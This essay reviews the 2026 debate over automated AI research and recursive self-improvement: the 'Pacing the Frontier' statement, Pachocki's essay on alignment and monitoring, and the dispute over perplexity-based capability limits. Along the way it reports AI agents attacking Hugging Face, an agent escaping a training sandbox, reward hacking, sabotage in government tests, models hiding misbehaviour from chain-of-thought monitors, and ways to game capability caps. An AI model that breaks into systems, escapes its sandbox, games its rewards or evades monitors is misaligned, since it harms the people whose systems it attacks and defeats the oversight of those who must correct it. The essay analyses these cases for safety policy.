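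Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

### Why the loop might stall, and why it might not

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three people who train models what technical obstacle would be the most likely reason if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, Weng's cofounder at Thinking Machines Lab, said research gets stuck wherever models are weakest, such as judgement and checking their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person "doesn't make you 100X more productive". He said a new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after about a month, and he did not know how often this cycle would repeat.

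Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, raised poor generalisation as a possible obstacle. AI might become extremely good at anything people can turn into a benchmark or a training environment, but stay much less useful everywhere else. He compared this to the gap between simulation and reality that Weng's robotics team had faced. But he thought it unlikely to block progress, because models trained with RL already show some skill at tasks outside their training.

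Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, wondered how far today's methods are from the best possible learner. He also set out the argument for a fast takeoff: once an agent is even 0.1% better at AI research than every human, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies, and their combined speed might overcome every other bottleneck.

Those copies would still share one supply of chips. If experiments are the main constraint, most copies would spend their time waiting for chips, and the hundred-thousandth would add almost nothing. If careful thought can replace many experiments, the copies could get much more out of the same chips. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is probably the strongest point in favour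 of a continuing loop, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

The sceptics' best evidence is about choosing research questions. The failures on METR's evaluation-design task and Epoch's research tasks both came from poor judgement, and Lambert had already argued that agents are much better at improving a single measure than at combining many ideas. People who expect a fast loop can answer that judgement is improving too, and that Anthropic's progress seems to have doubled while people were still making the important choices. If so, AI with mediocre judgement is already very useful, and better judgement would raise the limit on how much it can speed up research.

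In September, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI took a middle position, telling Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures were not strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI's rapidly rising spending on Codex suggested that researchers were getting real value from it, but some of the increase might have replaced earlier use of ChatGPT. He doubted that staff at the two labs had seen something decisive that outsiders had not.

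METR's report came out six weeks later and weakened that last point, since METR relied on evidence that outsiders can't see. But the report did not show that the acceleration would sustain itself. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, so a new training method can speed up progress without any feedback loop. It also cautioned that progress might have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

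### Measurements that would help

A lab can shorten the time between model releases by releasing smaller updates or spending more on each one, so measuring how quickly models improve with a fixed amount of computing power would be more informative. Suppose a lab needs 100 units of training compute to reach a certain score in January 2026 and 25 units a year later, which makes its methods four times as efficient. At the same pace, it would need 6.25 units in January 2028. At double the pace, a sixteenfold gain in a year, it would need about 1.6. The lab would also have to report how much computing power it used for experiments, because extra chips could produce the same speedup.

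A lab could test whether chips are the limit by giving some teams more computing power for experiments and others more agents, then comparing what they achieve. OpenAI nearly ran this experiment by accident in July, when computing power for RL fell sharply while researchers used agents more than ever. It has not published how much its research slowed.

A lab could also test judgement by having agents and experienced researchers rank the same list of proposed experiments, then running all of them to see whose favourites worked best. That would be expensive, but the lab could start with small models.

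If skill on checkable tasks carries over slowly to judgement, models' judgement should keep improving but stay roughly the same distance behind, perhaps a year. If it hardly carries over, the gap should widen with each new model, as Naam thinks it already has. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The quickest improvement would be to repeat METR's assessment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the same index and baseline period. If agents are the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should show a similar one, because its researchers use agents heavily.

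## July to December 2026: the arguments for continuing, slowing or setting limits

On 28 July 2026, three months before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, more than a thousand people in the industry released a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a way to control the speed of automated AI research. Weng had posted her resignation letter the day before, and OpenAI confirmed her return the day after. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day of release, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and staff of Thinking Machines Lab. Ilya Sutskever also signed. By the next day the statement had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

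The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned of "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* explains that they wanted governments to have the tools before needing them.

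This is a request for tools to slow or stop automated research, so someone who thinks it is too early to use them could still sign it. That may be why people from so many competing companies did. The tools would matter a lot, because a government that wanted to limit automated research today would have to ask each lab how much of its computing power its agents were using and trust the answer.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In this version, two labs choose whether to slow down. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is, first for lab A and then for lab B.

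| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Labs A and B each get one more point by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had raced.

The trap depends on a lab valuing the outcome of racing ahead alone at 4, though. A lab that thinks it might lose control of its own AI this way could value that outcome at only 2. It would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did too, and would mainly need a way to check that the rival was doing so. Anyone who takes the danger as seriously as the signatories do should be closer to this second case, where good monitoring could achieve a lot even without heavy penalties.

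After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman also said on a podcast that AI companies might have to slow down to give society "enough time" to prepare for new levels of capability.

### "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's most detailed case for caution came from Pachocki (2026), who directed its research. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, the day the company announced its research intern, he argued that AI was on course for recursive self-improvement and that nobody was ready for the consequences.

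Pachocki thinks progress comes mainly from computing power, and that new algorithms are largely discovered along the way. Automated research extends the role of computing power, because a lab can then use it to generate ideas as well as to train models. Based on internal results, which he did not publish, Pachocki has "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

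He describes AI as "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple step an enormous number of times, and nobody can fully describe the resulting system. He also points out that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous if it beats people at enough things, even if it doesn't beat them at everything.

Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to achieve the goal someone gives it. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new, including when it believes nobody is watching. He worries mostly about value alignment and thinks both of the main ways to train for it have serious weaknesses.

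One approach is to use reinforcement learning, with another AI usually grading the model's actions against written principles. This works well in typical cases but depends on what the training covered. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a boundary against tricking people into giving them access, but they still broke into the computers.

The other approach is to shape the model through the text it learns from, for instance by adding examples of good behaviour. But later training on very hard tasks can weaken the effect. The model may keep producing thoughts that sound aligned while twisting them to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

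He doesn't fully trust either method, so he puts great weight on checking the results. OpenAI has mainly bet on reading the model's chain of thought. If training grades only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning look good.

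Pachocki gives three reasons why this is becoming less reliable:

- Agents now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can no longer keep the reasoning completely separate from what it grades.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) lets models do more without writing down any reasoning.

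He hopes monitors with access to a model's internal activity can make up for some of this, but he still expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

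It is remarkable for OpenAI's chief scientist to write this, but "much longer" could mean three months or three years. His claim that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol is also hard to assess, because Astra's reasoning reveals less. A monitor may not be able to tell a model that misbehaves less from one that hides its misbehavior better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who admired the essay, found the claim jarring and wanted a more precise one, such as a figure for how much less Astra misbehaves in typical tasks.

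### Can automated alignment research keep up?

Pachocki doubts that people can soon develop a satisfactory theory of how AI generalises unless more powerful AI helps them. He therefore wants to direct automated research at alignment and build evidence for safety as models improve. He notes that some of the field's most useful safety methods, including RLHF and the monitoring of written reasoning, came out of general AI progress.

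One difficulty for this plan, according to the essay, is that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify, and alignment research needs both.

Some alignment problems can be scored. To stop a model from flattering its users, for example, a lab could count how often the model agreed with false statements, and agents could try different training methods until that number fell. The lab would have to choose the score carefully, since a model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect result. But Pachocki mainly worries about failures in new situations, for which nobody has a score yet.

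Looking for those failures takes judgement, and METR's tests of evaluation design suggest that models' judgement is still weak, though improving. Agents with the same weakness could generate thousands of safety proposals for a lab with too few people to sort through them.

Pachocki concedes that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough. Alignment could fall further behind even while agents speed it up. Suppose agents do the measurable parts of research ten times as fast and everything else twice as fast. If 80% of capabilities work is measurable, it goes 5.6 times as fast. If only half of alignment work is measurable, it goes 3.3 times as fast. These shares are invented, but capabilities research probably has more benchmarks.

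A lab that uses a model to work out how to align its successor also needs to be able to trust that model. GPT-5.6 Sol only rarely continued sabotage in the UK government's tests, but such a lab needs to catch the rare cases too.

### Warning of a danger while building it

The obvious objection to Pachocki's essay is that OpenAI is working towards what he warns about. OpenAI said in its September figures on research that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". It had rehired Weng weeks earlier to help speed up its research.

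Kahn sees a circular argument in the essay, because Pachocki writes that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. The argument is less circular if another company or country will build dangerous systems anyway, because defenders would then need good models to find and fix weaknesses first. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so faster development could produce new attackers as well as new defenders. Pachocki also says defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

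He replies to the wider objection by saying that OpenAI focuses on RSI because he believes it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that the field should not necessarily accelerate research greatly. In terms of the table above, he thinks OpenAI has to race while the others race, but would prefer everyone to slow down.

Whether this justifies OpenAI's choice depends on how much good the company does by staying in front. It seems to have some influence. When Pachocki published confidential figures about OpenAI's models in November, Anthropic responded with its own within two weeks, which it probably would not have done for a company that had fallen far behind. But OpenAI's progress also gives its rivals the same reason to hurry that theirs gives OpenAI.

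Mowshowitz agreed with Pachocki that no lab was ready to keep going at full speed. But he wrote that the default plan at OpenAI and the other top labs was still to move quickly towards RSI. He pointed to Pachocki's remark that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gave this lower priority because RSI and automated alignment research seemed more urgent. Mowshowitz would rather have AI that was better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself. He also noted that an automated alignment researcher and a self-improving AI look like very similar technologies.

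That similarity is a serious problem for Pachocki's plan. An agent that can design a training method to make models more honest can probably design one to make them more capable, so OpenAI can't easily build an agent that does only the former. OpenAI can choose how to use the agent, but the competition it cites as its reason for pursuing RSI will also affect that choice.

Pachocki wants policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them, so that restraint doesn't depend on individual companies. Alongside its September figures, OpenAI again called for a law requiring AI companies to track their progress towards RSI in public.

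Such a law would need to say what companies must track. Otherwise, one might report its agents' running time, which rises when agents get stuck, while another reported lines of code. Public tracking would only show how fast a lab was moving, so a regulator would also need a limit to make the lab slow down. In November, OpenAI proposed a way to set one.

### Measuring a model by how well it predicts

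On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

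and perplexity is e raised to that power. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes it as a measure of the model's "surprise". Here are two imaginary models predicting three tokens in a line of code:

| Token that came next | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| total | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| + | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| **Perplexity** | 4 | 2 |
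| **Log-perplexity** | 1.39 | 0.69 |

On average, model A is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and model B as if between two. To predict code this well, a model has to learn a lot about what the code is for. Pachocki therefore thinks better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, and will remain so no matter how much of the research AI does.

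He published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Falling from 0.90, roughly GPT-4o's level in 2024, to 0.69 would take more than nine years at the old rate and about 16 months at the new one.

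The sudden change might partly come from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, and thinks the figures should make people more confident that progress is speeding up.

In his essay, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Altman endorsed the idea, calling the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

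Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman turned it into a broader policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

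Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Altman and Brockman said that pausing alone had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would stop cautious labs from falling behind.

But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). That is a bit harsh for a first proposal, and Pachocki had at least named a range of perplexity to worry about. But the proposal doesn't require anyone to do anything differently until a lab commits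 to a number.

Choosing the number would be difficult. Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. A limit of 0.70 could fall just before a dangerous ability appears, well after it does, or nowhere near one.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He agreed that the industry must avoid RSI without human oversight, but thought perplexity, which he usually called pretraining loss, would make a poor limit on its own.

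His main objection was that it leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures he used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

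A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet likewise have almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz had already noticed that OpenAI's perplexity barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Someone watching only perplexity would have missed most of the progress from reasoning models.

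In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall. At that rate, scores that normally rise ten points a year would still rise about five under a cap. Ivanov gives a range of 35% to 75% and warns that the result may not carry over to closed models. A real cap would probably slow progress less than this suggests, since labs would move money and chips from pretraining to other ways of improving their models. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, its researchers found other uses for their chips within a week.

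Kaplan was next concerned that a lab under a cap would cheat by making its models look worse. He thought it could adjust training so that the loss rose while the model stayed just as capable. For example, a model that gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of about 1.65. A second model that gets 85% right but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has a perplexity of about 2.01, because its mistakes are penalized heavily. The second model is more accurate but further from the limit. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that cases like this can occur, because a more confident model needs a matching rise in accuracy to have a lower perplexity.

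Even honest labs would have trouble comparing their perplexity scores. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If a model gives a word a probability of 0.25 as a single token, the perplexity is 4. If the same word takes two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the whole word still has a probability of 0.25, but the perplexity per token is only 2. Anthropic's models would therefore seem closer to the limit than they were. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct. They are right, since labs could measure perplexity per character instead, though they would still have to agree on which text to use.

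Kaplan's remaining objection, which seems the most important for safety, is that a cap only on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he thinks models are more likely to learn to act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's warning signs before the Hugging Face attack included an agent that earned a reward for copying a program it was supposed to recreate.

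OpenAI's measure still has some merit, because it is taken early in a model's development, before reinforcement learning can teach the model to game a test. Kaplan accepts that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, so a very low loss would still be a useful warning. Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", which could include most of what Kaplan wants.

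Kaplan would add a measure of a model's ability after all its training, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the labs, as METR did at Anthropic. Although the two companies disagree about perplexity, their positions overlap on monitoring, since Altman and Brockman also wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor the models.

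Replying to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a lab could obey a limit on models while still finding better training methods, then make a sudden leap when the limit ended. He would rather cap computing power or require a delay before labs use new models. A rule based only on the size of each training run might also miss many models. According to Faisal, Anthropic revealed on 4 December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

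Amodei has proposed the kind of delay Stein-Perlman favours. After training a model that advances the frontier, a lab would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. In late November, Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.

For a team like Weng's, a delay could matter more than a perplexity limit, because it would apply directly to the loop in which each model helps build the next. If a lab finished a new model every 90 days and had to wait 30 days before its researchers could use it, each round might stretch to 120 days. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since the researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.
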